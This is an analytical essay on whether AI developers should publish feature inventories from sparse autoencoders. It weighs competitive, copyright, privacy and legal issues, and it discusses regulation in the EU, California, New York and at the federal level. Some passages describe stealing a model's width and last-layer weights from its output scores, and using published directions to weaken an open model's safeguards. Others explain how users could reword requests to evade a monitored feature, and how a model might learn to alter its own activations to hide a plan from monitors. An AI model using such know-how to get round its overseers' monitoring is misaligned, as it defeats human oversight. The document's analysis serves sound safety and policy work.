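A list of labels would reveal little that outsiders can't already learn by using the model. The passages published with the labels carry the main legal risk, because they may contain copyrighted or personal text. Competitors could learn from a dictionary's weights how wide one of the model's internal layers is and how the model arranges concepts there. Attackers could use the weights only if they could also run the model.

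| Release level | Competitors | Litigants and private persons | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: labels | A rough idea of the subjects the model has learned | Names of works and people | Subjects that the developer might monitor |
| 2: examples and statistics | How common each subject is in the developer's text sample | Passages from books, articles or private messages | Samples of text that activate a feature strongly |
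| 3: dictionary weights | The layer's width and the angles between concepts | Little more | Feature directions, useful to anyone who can run the model |
| 4: running model | Internal readings for any text, which could help in copying the model | A way to test the model on a particular work | A way to test wordings against a monitored feature |

### What competitors could learn

OpenAI left the size and architecture of GPT-4 out of its technical report, citing competition and safety. A single published feature direction would disclose part of this, because it has as many numbers as the activations do. In a standard model, the width also helps to estimate the total size:

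parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width²

For GPT-3, which has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, the formula gives 174 billion parameters, very close to the actual 175 billion. For Kimi K2, which has 61 layers and a width of 7,168, it gives about 38 billion, but the model has a trillion. Kimi K2's layers contain many alternative blocks of neurons, only a few of which process any one token. Width is a much less reliable guide to the size of a model with this design.

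Outsiders have also worked out widths without the developer's help. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did so using the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. The model's last step multiplies an activation by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Suppose the activation has only two numbers, the vocabulary has three tokens, and the rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third score always equals the sum of the first two. An outsider who sees this in every response can conclude that the three scores come from only two numbers. To find a real model's width, the outsider collects several thousand responses and counts how many are independent of the others.

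Carlini and colleagues found that two older OpenAI models had widths of 1,024 and 2,048, and recovered each model's entire last weight matrix for under $20. Finding the width of GPT-3.5-Turbo cost less than $200. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder, so they evidently thought the information was worth protecting.

Padding the directions with extra numbers and scrambling the result would not hide the layer's width, because the directions would still span only as many dimensions as the layer has. Adding random noise might not help much either. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, found on a toy model that the dimension count remained correct even when the noise was as large as the scores.

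A dictionary for a middle layer would contain information that queries probably can't provide. In Khilar's toy model, 1,792 of the 2,048 numbers in one weight matrix can change without affecting any output, so no number of queries would reveal them. The share is high because the inputs occupy only 8 of the 64 dimensions, and Khilar leaves the question open for realistic models. A rival could not simply copy the dictionary's directions into its own model, because that model would arrange concepts differently. It could try to train its model to reproduce the angles between the directions, but it is unclear whether that would be worth the effort.

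An easier way to copy a model's abilities is distillation, which means sending the model many prompts and training another model on the answers. OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of this in early 2025, and Anthropic made similar accusations against several Chinese developers in 2026. An inventory at levels 1 to 3 would hardly help with distillation, because it contains no answers.

Level 4 could help someone copy the model a good deal. Each token of an answer is one choice from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, so it carries at most 17 bits of information. A list of the 300 features active on that token, out of 34 million, could carry up to about 5,500 bits, even without the features' strengths. The real figure would be far lower because many features tend to occur together, but a copier would still learn much more from each token than from the answer alone. A developer that offered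 this service for a closed model would have to limit who could use it and how much.

Statistics on the features could also hint at the training data. Suppose a feature for Arabic script fires on 0.12% of tokens, 80% of those tokens are Arabic, and the feature catches 75% of all Arabic tokens. The share of Arabic in the sample is then

0.12% × 0.80 / 0.75 ≈ 0.13%.

A rival could repeat this for other languages, programming and mathematics. But the result describes the text the developer used to measure the features, and that text need not resemble the model's training data. The features in Goodfire's dictionaries for Llama, for example, partly reflect the text used to find them. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) reports features for repeated elements of chat data, such as the date of the model's knowledge cutoff, and traces others to the public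 conversations used to train the dictionary. A developer could therefore protect its training mix by measuring feature frequencies on a public collection of text.

The examples may reveal more valuable secrets than the statistics do. If some come from the tasks a developer uses to train its model to use tools, rivals would see what those tasks look like and how the developer scores them.

### What trade secret law protects

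American and European law define a trade secret in similar terms. The information must not be generally known or easy to obtain, it must have commercial value because of that, and its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. A model's width, its training mix, its dictionary and the methods behind them could all qualify.

The law prohibits people from obtaining such information by theft or breach of confidence, but it generally allows them to discover it independently or by taking apart a product they acquired lawfully. A company that trains its own dictionary for Meta's Llama therefore takes no secret from Goodfire. A chatbot's answers also aren't secret from the customers who receive them, so developers rely heavily on their terms of service and on closing accounts to prevent distillation.

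Publishing information permanently ends its trade secret protection. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court explained that owners lose their property right in a trade secret if they disclose it to people who have no duty to keep it confidential. Protection also ends for anything readers can easily work out from what was published. For example, a developer that published one feature direction could no longer treat the layer's width as secret, because readers could find it by counting the entries in the vector.

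A developer keeps legal protection for whatever it does not publish. It could publish labels for one layer and keep the directions, the other layers and its training methods secret. It could also show the full dictionary to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, or to a regulator with a legal duty of confidentiality, without losing that protection.

Protecting trade secrets is a strong reason not to publish training tasks, but a weaker reason not to publish a feature dictionary. A dictionary costs far less to make than a frontier model costs to train, and a competitor can't use it to run the model it describes.

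### Copyrighted and private text in the examples

A large inventory would quote a lot of text. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 12 million live features. An inventory of that size with ten 30-token examples per feature would contain 3.6 billion tokens of quoted text, about as much as 27,000 novels. Many passages would overlap, but readers might be able to join fragments from the same book into longer extracts.

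Putting these passages online copies them, regardless of what the model stores. Copyright law often permits short quotations, but a developer would have trouble showing that millions of automatically selected passages all qualify. The risk starts at level 2, because a label seldom quotes more than a few words.

An example might also show that the developer had a copy of a work, which claimants often struggle to prove. In a 2026 lecture summarised in RC Trust's *When language models remember too much*, the computer scientist Ivan Habernal said that tests for whether a book was in a model's training data can provide evidence but not definitive proof.

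Such proof matters in a case before the EU's highest court, in which Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news sites, alleges that Google used its articles to train the models behind Gemini. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the court to treat the questions about training as inadmissible. One reason, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), was that there was no evidence that Google had used the articles for training. An inventory that quoted one of the articles would have been some evidence, although the passage might have come from text that Google used only to find examples for the inventory.

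Publishing a feature's examples can also expose personal information. For one feature in Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, Neuronpedia takes the examples from 10,000 prompts in a collection of real people's chatbot conversations. That collection was already public, so the page exposes nothing new, but a company that used its own customers' conversations would be publishing private messages. The feature's label, "Burberry, Gebiss, ebikes, arbres", looks like a list of words from the examples, which suggests that even level 1 can leak fragments of the text.

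Rare features are the most likely to expose someone. If a feature fires once in every ten million tokens, a developer that searches 100 million tokens for examples will find about ten, possibly all from the same person's messages. Removing names would help, but the remaining details could still identify the person.

### Would a feature prove that a model had memorised a work?

*Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) counts more than a hundred pending lawsuits that accuse generative AI of copyright infringement. Some depend on whether the model itself contains a copy of a work. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) defines a model as having memorised a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of that data from the model.

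Two European courts reached different results in November 2025. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the music rights society GEMA complained that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songwriters. The Munich Regional Court compared the lyrics with the chatbot's answers to simple prompts and found the texts too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It decided that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained in the model" and that this was an infringement separate from the chatbot's answers. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) explains that the court did not decide how memorisation works because it considered the question irrelevant.

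EU law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of texts for patterns. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court accepted that this exception covers copying to assemble training data, but not memorisation in the model. *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a post on a Wolters Kluwer legal blog, objects that the court misunderstood machine learning and wrongly labelled memorisation as reproduction. OpenAI announced plans to appeal (Bird & Bird, *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*).

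The same Munich judges applied their reasoning to music in 2026, in a case against the song generator Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work imperfectly.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs. The judge called the model's weights "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt", in a passage quoted by IRIS Merlin, a European media law database. The training images took up about 220 terabytes and the weights 3.44 gigabytes, so the model could not have stored them all. It could still have stored a few, and the judge accepted that memorisation happens, but Getty had not shown that the model had memorised any of its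 works.

The Freelance sees a direct contradiction between the 2025 British and German rulings, whereas Taylor Wessing thinks the courts took comparable approaches and reached different results because the evidence differed. Taylor Wessing's reading is more convincing, since the London judge would have had a different question to answer if Getty had produced a memorised photograph.

Getty has appealed on a point of law, arguing that something can be an infringing copy even if it never contained a copy of the work. The judge who gave permission to appeal saw "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025, *Press Gazette*). The Court of Appeal took up the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that a win for Getty might affect only the downloadable version of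 the model, because the web version's weights stay on servers abroad.

None of these rulings dealt with feature inventories, so we can only infer their relevance. A feature labelled with a song's title would be weak evidence of memorisation, because a model can learn about a famous song from reviews and conversations without storing the lyrics. The Munich court didn't need evidence from inside the model because the chatbot's answers contained the lyrics. A claimant who couldn't get the model to produce the lyrics would probably not win by pointing to a feature's label.

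An inventory would be more useful for deciding what to test. A publisher with 10,000 songs could search the labels for them and, if it found 40, test those first. With level 4 access, it could also strengthen a song's feature and see whether the model recited the lyrics. Even if it did, that might not be enough under current law to show that the model contains a copy. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find a copy in a model only if extracting the work is straightforward, and manipulating the model's internals is not.

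Developers could try to cite an inventory in their defence, but the lack of a feature for a song would prove very little, because dictionaries miss many features. A private inventory could still end up in court, since judges can order companies to disclose internal documents. Publication would therefore mainly help potential claimants who haven't yet sued.

### What attackers could do with a dictionary

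People who can run an open-weight model can use its internal directions to weaken its safeguards, as Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* acknowledges. For a closed model, published directions are useless to an attacker unless the developer's service offers steering or someone steals the weights. A thief could also make a new dictionary of directions from the weights, so the published one would mostly save time and money. The directions would not work in another company's model.

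The risk of misuse from publishing directions is greatest for models whose weights are already open, but the dictionary adds least to the risk there, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can already retrain the model or train a dictionary for it. McGrath and colleagues argued in 2024 that open dictionaries did not meaningfully increase the risk from biological weapons or persuasion, because the leading open models were not capable enough. That argument weakens as open models improve, and Goodfire promised to keep tracking these risks.

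Google, Alibaba, Goodfire and independent researchers have all released dictionaries, and no serious harm from these releases has come to public attention. This record is reassuring but limited, because most of the models were well behind the frontier when their dictionaries came out, and nobody can observe what people do with the files on their own computers.

### Would naming monitored features help people evade them?

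Barez and colleagues mention adaptive evasion, in which a model learns to hide suspicious activity, as one problem with monitoring its features. A user might also try to word requests so that a monitored feature does not activate.

Knowing the feature's name would not help a user of a closed model much. Suppose each rewording of a harmful request has an independent 10% chance of getting past a monitor. A user who tries 20 versions has an 88% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.9²⁰), without knowing anything about features. The developer's best defence is to notice an account that keeps triggering the monitor, and this works just as well if the feature's name is public.

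Level 4 access would help the user much more, because they could see how strongly the feature responded to each version and keep the changes that weakened the response. A developer could prevent this by leaving monitored features out of a public service and showing them only to approved auditors.

A complete inventory may even be safer to publish than a short list. If a developer monitored 50 features out of 34 million and didn't say which, an attacker would have to guess from the labels, and thousands might look relevant. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives more direct clues by naming several features that Anthropic used to flag transcripts, a risk Anthropic evidently considered acceptable.

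A published inventory would probably end up in the training data of later models. To exploit it, a model would have to learn that developers monitor a concept, recognise when its own activations represented that concept, and then change them while still carrying out its plan. The features' identifying numbers would not help, because a model trained from scratch has different features. But the concepts and the developer's reasons for monitoring them would probably be much the same.

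Researchers have shown that models can pick up behaviours from documents that describe those behaviours. AuditBench and the hidden-objective game both relied on this, but they trained their models on such documents deliberately, whereas an inventory would be a tiny part of an ordinary training set. At 400 tokens per entry, 12 million entries come to 4.8 billion tokens, or about 0.03% of the 15 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 3. System cards and research papers already explain how developers monitor their models, and do so more clearly than an inventory would. A developer could also filter its own inventory out of its training data, though it couldn't make other companies do the same.

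### What developers could withhold, and at what cost

Goodfire has already published a redacted inventory. According to its safety page, the company removed features for dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour before releasing its tools for Llama. It removed the features themselves, not just their labels, from the downloadable dictionaries. The documentation for these dictionaries states that "toxic features were removed" from them as well, and Goodfire invites safety researchers to request access to the missing ones.

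McGrath and colleagues report that Goodfire removed about 30% of the features from the dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% from the one for Llama 3.3 70B. Both percentages include harmful features and dead ones, which never fired, so readers can't tell how many of the removed features were harmful. Most of the harmful ones related to graphic descriptions of crimes in the chat data.

Redacting features from an inventory does little to stop a determined attacker when the model's weights are public. Goodfire trained its dictionaries on a public dataset, so anyone with the skills can train another on the same text and will probably recover many of the missing concepts. Withholding labels is no more effective. Goodfire offered its labels only through its own software, but Neuronpedia later produced a separate set for the 70B dictionary.

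Outsiders who can run the model could also use reconstruction errors to infer which subjects were redacted. If a removed feature has a direction of length 1 and would have had the value a, the squared reconstruction error rises by about a², so a feature with the value 5 adds about 25. If features for violent crime were removed, for example, text about it would show unusually large errors.

For closed models, redaction protects information better but makes the inventory less credible, since a developer could use the same excuse to hide embarrassing entries. It also makes the most important searches less informative. If 60% of comparable facts have features, as in the London boroughs example, a failed search lowers the probability that the model knows a given fact from 50% to 29%. If the developer withholds nine in ten entries on the subject, only 6% of such facts still have a visible entry,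 and a failed search lowers the probability only to about 48%.

A developer could limit this damage by publishing how many entries it withheld in each category and why, and by letting an auditor check a random sample. Readers could then see from a statement such as "212 entries on pathogens and 9 on cyberattacks" where their searches are unreliable, without learning what the entries contain.

The developer can often replace examples instead of withholding the entry. It could take new ones from text that is out of copyright or freely licensed, although such text may not mention recent or specialised subjects. It could also have a language model write them. In the sensitivity tests by Tian and colleagues, model-written texts usually activated the intended feature, but not always, so the developer would need to check each one.

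Synthetic examples avoid most copyright and privacy problems, but they can make a feature seem more specific than it is. If a language model is asked to write passages about sharks, they will leave out any unrelated text that also activates the feature. The developer could reduce this problem by letting auditors compare the synthetic passages with the originals, and by publishing the share of generated passages that failed to activate the feature.

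Delaying publication by a year would help protect commercial information, because competitors would learn about a model that its developer had probably replaced. But customers and regulators would have had to decide whether to trust that model without the inventory, and publication would still expose any private messages in the inventory's examples.

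## Does any law require this, and could existing law accommodate it?

No known law requires a developer to disclose the features its model has learned, to the public or a regulator. The main laws on frontier models, in the European Union, California and New York, require documents about testing and risk management. A developer can comply with all three without training a sparse autoencoder. It could still include an inventory in its disclosures under each law, although in the EU probably only officials would see it. It could also include one under Illinois law, which has added compulsory audits.

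| Law | What the public sees | What only officials or auditors see | Clearest opening for an inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A summary of the training content; under a voluntary code, some summaries of safety documents | Technical documentation, full safety reports and, in an investigation, the model itself | An addition to the list of required documentation |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | A promise in the developer's own framework |
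| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | New rules on reporting or publication |
| Illinois' SB 315 | A safety framework, model reports and published audit results | The evidence behind the audit | Evidence for the yearly audit |

### The European Union

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and provide it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Annex XI lists the contents, including the model's architecture, number of parameters, training process, data and energy use. The closest requirement to an inventory is a clause on what the model is designed to optimise for and "the relevance of the different parameters". A developer could include a feature dictionary in its documentation to help address this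 clause. But the clause concerns design choices, not what the model learned, so an ordinary account of the design would satisfy it.

Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risks, a category meant for the most capable models. These developers must assess and reduce those risks, and test their models with methods that reflect the state of the art. If regulators came to regard feature dictionaries as state of the art, developers might have to use them. It is hard to argue that feature dictionaries meet that standard today, because ordinary probes usually detect known risks better. Even if they did, Annex XI would require developers to describe the evaluation and its results, not to provide the whole dictionary.

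The Commission's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, turns these duties into a standard documentation form and a chapter on safety and security. The form follows Annex XI and has no field for learned features. Under the safety chapter, signatories send the AI Office a report on each model's risks. According to a policy brief listed with GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), they also commit to describing how they intend the model to behave. An inventory would instead describe what training produced, whether or not the developer intended it.

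Very little of this material reaches the public. Article 53 requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, but the technical documentation goes to regulators and, in part, to companies that build on the model. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing more, but it requires them to publish summaries of their safety documents only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive.

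The Commission could still require inventories under the Act without a new law. Article 53 lets it amend Annex XI to keep up with technology, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. If it added inventories to the annex, developers would have to keep one and give it to regulators on request. A duty to publish inventories would probably need new legislation, because Annex XI only covers what developers document for regulators.

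Investigators already have a more direct route than a published inventory. Article 91 lets the Commission request any further information it needs to assess compliance, which could include a dictionary the developer has already made. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself if the documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access through the developer's programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording seems broad enough to cover activations, which would amount to level 4 access. With that access, the office could train its own dictionary instead of relying on the developer's.

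The Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The fines enforce duties already in the Act, so the Commission can't fine a developer merely for having no feature inventory.

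A stricter rule could also delay Europeans' access to new models. Another paper that GovAI lists, from June 2026, examines cases in which companies released frontier models late or not at all in the EU and UK. If an inventory took months to make and check, requiring one at launch would give companies another reason to wait.

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. With each new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card that contains this information meets the reporting requirement.

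The law does not mention a model's internal features. It encourages, but expressly does not require, disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice. A developer could therefore attach an inventory to its system card, and would face no penalty for leaving one out.

If a large developer promised an inventory in its framework, SB 53 would make that promise enforceable. The law requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The developer could later withdraw the promise by changing the framework and publishing a justification within 30 days. Keeping the promise could also cost much more than the penalty. The earlier estimates were about $870,000 for one layer and $50 million for a 60-layer model.

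SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer removed every entry on biological weapons from its inventory and then cited their absence as evidence of safety, the Attorney General could argue that this was misleading. An honest labelling error probably wouldn't violate the law, which exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

The rules on redaction would suit an inventory well. Developers may remove information from the documents they have to publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. A developer publishing an inventory under these rules could state how many entries on pathogens it left out, and investigators could later ask for the full version.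 But the rules cover only legally required documents, so they might not apply to an inventory that a developer added voluntarily.

Some information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to it. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts as an incident only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A deception feature that fires during training would not be an incident by itself. The reports are exempt from California's public records law.

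### Can California check what developers report?

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 study of how to implement SB 53, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. They recommend that California strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They expect some early decisions to matter for years, including how much detail the frameworks should contain.

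The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation is much less confident about the "verify" half. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), it objects that the law lacks a systematic way to check compliance and will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The statute largely supports this criticism. It protects whistleblowers and lets the Attorney General sue, but it gives no agency the power to run a company's model or read its activations. If a developer published a level 2 inventory under SB 53, California would have no routine way to check whether the examples were genuine.

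California has since begun to create a profession that could do such checks. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October 2026 article by another advocacy group, the Transparency Coalition, describes two new California laws. SB 813 starts work on standards for independent verifiers, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors and bars unregistered ones from working. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the state is due to certify verifiers by 2028. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors.

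Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and includes rules on publishing the results. An auditor could use a feature dictionary as evidence without the developer releasing it.

### New York

New York offers the clearest legal route to a public inventory. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the New York State Senate's amended text, copies many of California's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and redactions. It allows 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California, and its maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation.

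The important difference for inventories is section 1429, which authorises a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to make rules implementing the act. The office also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if these would facilitate safety and transparency. It could cite this section to require developers to submit an inventory to it or publish one.

A developer would have grounds to object. The section lets the office *consider* such requirements, which is weaker than letting it impose them. Its examples are information after a safety incident, plans for sharing information and copies of safety frameworks, all much closer to ordinary compliance documents than a catalogue of 34 million features. The office would have a stronger case for a modest requirement, such as a description of any interpretability evidence the developer relied on, with the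 relevant entries attached.

The office would also have to write its own rules on what developers could withhold. The act's existing right to redact applies to documents published under section 1421 and might not cover an inventory required under section 1429.

### Federal proposals

Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

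| Proposal | Who would examine models | Main requirement | Possible use of an inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards | Evaluators could use the developer's dictionary or make their own |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before release | Developers could submit one in support of an application |
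| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Verifiers could ask for one |

The last column is an inference, since Hashim and colleagues do not mention feature inventories. The SAFE AI Act would do the most for outside scrutiny of a model's internals, because its evaluators would test models before the company used them, even in-house. They might get level 4 access, depending on the final text. The public might not learn anything from their work, and most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill that would have required independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, but the revised version has no Republican sponsor.

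For now, federal oversight rests on voluntary agreements. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding. In August, the White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing models, but it had not released the framework when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September. Auditors could ask for a feature dictionary under such arrangements, but a company could refuse without breaking any law.

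### The "audit gap"

Seth and Sankarapu argue that laws like these have a deeper problem because governments now ask for evidence that models have no hidden objectives and will not escape control, but the tests that developers and outside evaluators run show only how a model behaves. They use the term *audit gap* for the difference between the access needed to produce the evidence a law asks for and the access independent checkers have.

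Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments. For each one, they recorded its explicit request, what must be true of a model for that request to make sense, what evidence would satisfy it, and how much access to the model that evidence requires. They rated access on Casper and colleagues' scale, with a top step above white-box for checks by state bodies that have special legal powers.

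In the table, an instrument is green if evaluators routinely get at least the level of access it assumes. If they get less, it is amber when structured access could close the gap and red when the necessary access is not in use at scale. The three red rows are SB 53, the vetoed Californian bill that preceded it (SB 1047) and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Sixteen rows are amber, and one (Singapore's testing scheme, AI Verify) is part green and part amber. A United Nations resolution has no colour.

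These colours do not follow from the definition. Eight of the amber instruments, including the Code of Practice, rely only on behavioural access, which outside evaluators already have, so they should be green. SB 53 and Article 55 have the same access code (behavioural plus documentation), but SB 53 is red and Article 55 is amber. The colours seem to reflect a separate judgement about whether behavioural evidence could ever prove the claims that Seth and Sankarapu read into each text.

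That reading is doubtful for SB 53. They write that the statute requires claims about the "absence of hidden objectives", but it does not. It requires developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks and to summarise what they found. A developer can comply by reporting honestly that its tests were inconclusive. Article 55 likewise requires developers to assess and reduce risks, not to prove that there are none. The red row for high-risk systems rests partly on Article 14, under which human overseers must be able to interpret a system's output correctly. But a recruiter, for example, can often learn what a job applicant's score means without examining the model's activations.

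The paper also contains factual slips. It states that SB 53 dropped civil penalties, but the law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 is one of only four rows the authors checked against the legal text. They count four red rows in the discussion, but the table shows three. They also list a United Arab Emirates strategy among instruments adopted after 2019, though their own reference list dates it to 2017.

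Both authors work for Lexsi Labs, part of a company that offers tools for explaining and monitoring AI models, so their employer could benefit from rules that demand internal evidence. However, they propose only a voluntary pilot and acknowledge several weaknesses. One is that many laws may require only documented procedures by design, because full verification is impossible.

The argument is stronger than the coding. Clean results on behavioural tests cannot rule out a hidden objective, and officials may be tempted to treat a long transparency report as if it did. Seth and Sankarapu recommend that legal texts distinguish claims that tests can settle, such as a limit on measured bias, from claims that something is absent from the model. This distinction would be useful whether or not inventories are published, and it also applies to inventories, which cannot prove absence either.

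### What a regulator would need first

A regulator would first have to decide on a purpose, because the laws limit what it can reasonably ask for. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define catastrophic risk as a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If 5,000 of a model's 34 million features were related to such risks, 99.985% of a full inventory would be irrelevant to that definition. A rule meant to help the public find questions to ask could justify a broad catalogue, but one meant to verify a developer's claim about weapons would need far fewer entries, along with access to the model.

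The rule would then have to define what counts as an inventory. Otherwise, a developer could comply by publishing labels for only its smallest dictionary. A standard format would need to specify at least the model version, the layers, the size and sparsity of the dictionary, the text sample and the labelling method. Regulators have no such standard to adopt. If one emerged, SB 53 would already require large developers to describe their approach to incorporating relevant standards and best practices, but not to follow any particular one.

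Legislators would be wise to leave these details to an agency. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study of the Californian, New York and Illinois laws, favours mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Interpretability methods have changed quickly too. A statute written in 2024 would probably have named sparse autoencoders, but by 2026 Anthropic was also using natural language autoencoders, which produce no fixed list of features.

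Quality thresholds are hard to set because even largely random dictionaries can get high label scores. Regulators could first require a comparison with a random baseline, then set minimum scores once they know which scores predict useful entries. Any minimum could work as in Seth and Sankarapu's pilot, where a developer and its chosen auditor can agree on stricter standards but not weaker ones.

Any requirement would also depend on having people who can check the inventories. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a proposal for federal testing, warns that an agency can enforce a requirement only to the extent that it has the staff and tools to keep up with releases. It counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. If each of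 the five released four models a year and checking each inventory took six person-weeks, the checks would take 120 person-weeks a year, or two to three full-time specialists. Training independent dictionaries and running experiments on each model would require many more specialists.

Independence may be as hard to secure as expertise. Officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Private auditors may depend on the developers they investigate for resources. When the evaluator METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's models on the company Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 worth of tokens and relied on computing credits that OpenAI had paid for. New York's law avoids part of this problem by charging large developers a share of its new office's costs, so the office does not have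 to negotiate payment for each investigation.

Money alone may not keep the specialists. Of the contributors to the Carnegie study, one writer has since moved to Anthropic, an adviser has moved to OpenAI, and another writer has joined California's Office of Emergency Services. A regulator that wanted people who can audit feature dictionaries would have to recruit from an even smaller group and compete for them with the companies it was supposed to check.

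## Which form of disclosure would serve outsiders best?

Most outsiders would learn more from a short list of safety concepts with test results than from a catalogue of millions of features. An auditor with level 4 access would have to check the results, because ordinary readers couldn't. Researchers are the main exception, because a full dictionary is very useful to them if they can also run the model. Newer tools that describe activations in sentences have replaced dictionaries for some tasks inside companies, but the developer of a closed model would find these tools harder to share.

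### What different readers would do with an inventory

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue that AI companies should identify a report's readers and the decisions those readers face before choosing what to put in it. They borrow a test from financial reporting, under which information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's main readers. Both have spent decades on corporate reporting and have ties to the Partnership on AI, whose draft disclosure recommendations they promote. They don't discuss feature inventories, but their test is easy to apply to them.

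A researcher deciding what to study next could use a dictionary's weights and a model they can run to look for unknown mechanisms, test the labels or compare the features with their own. Level 2 disclosure for a closed model would give them hypotheses they couldn't test.

An auditor has to decide whether a developer's claims are true. The auditor would use the inventory to decide where to look, but would also have to check it, because it is one of those claims. An auditor with level 4 access can train a separate dictionary, and would probably trust that more than the inventory.

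Journalists would search for words like "blackmail" and find them, because any capable model represents the concept. A headline about a model's 400 features for lying could be accurate and still mislead nearly all its readers. A careful reporter could do better by asking the company why a particular feature fires on customer service conversations, though the company might be the only one able to answer.

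Suppose a bank is choosing between two models to handle complaints. It wants to know how often each one promises a refund that the bank doesn't offer, and it couldn't learn that from a catalogue of either model's features. The bank might have some use for a list of changes between versions, which could help it decide what to test again after an update.

A regulator has to decide whether a developer has followed the rules and, under some proposed laws, whether it may release a model. To do this, the regulator needs evidence about specific claims that can be compared across companies. Allison-Hope and Wallace recommend standard formats, uniform methods and a predictable schedule. Inventories currently do badly on the first two, because the number and content of the features depend heavily on the dictionary size and the random seed.

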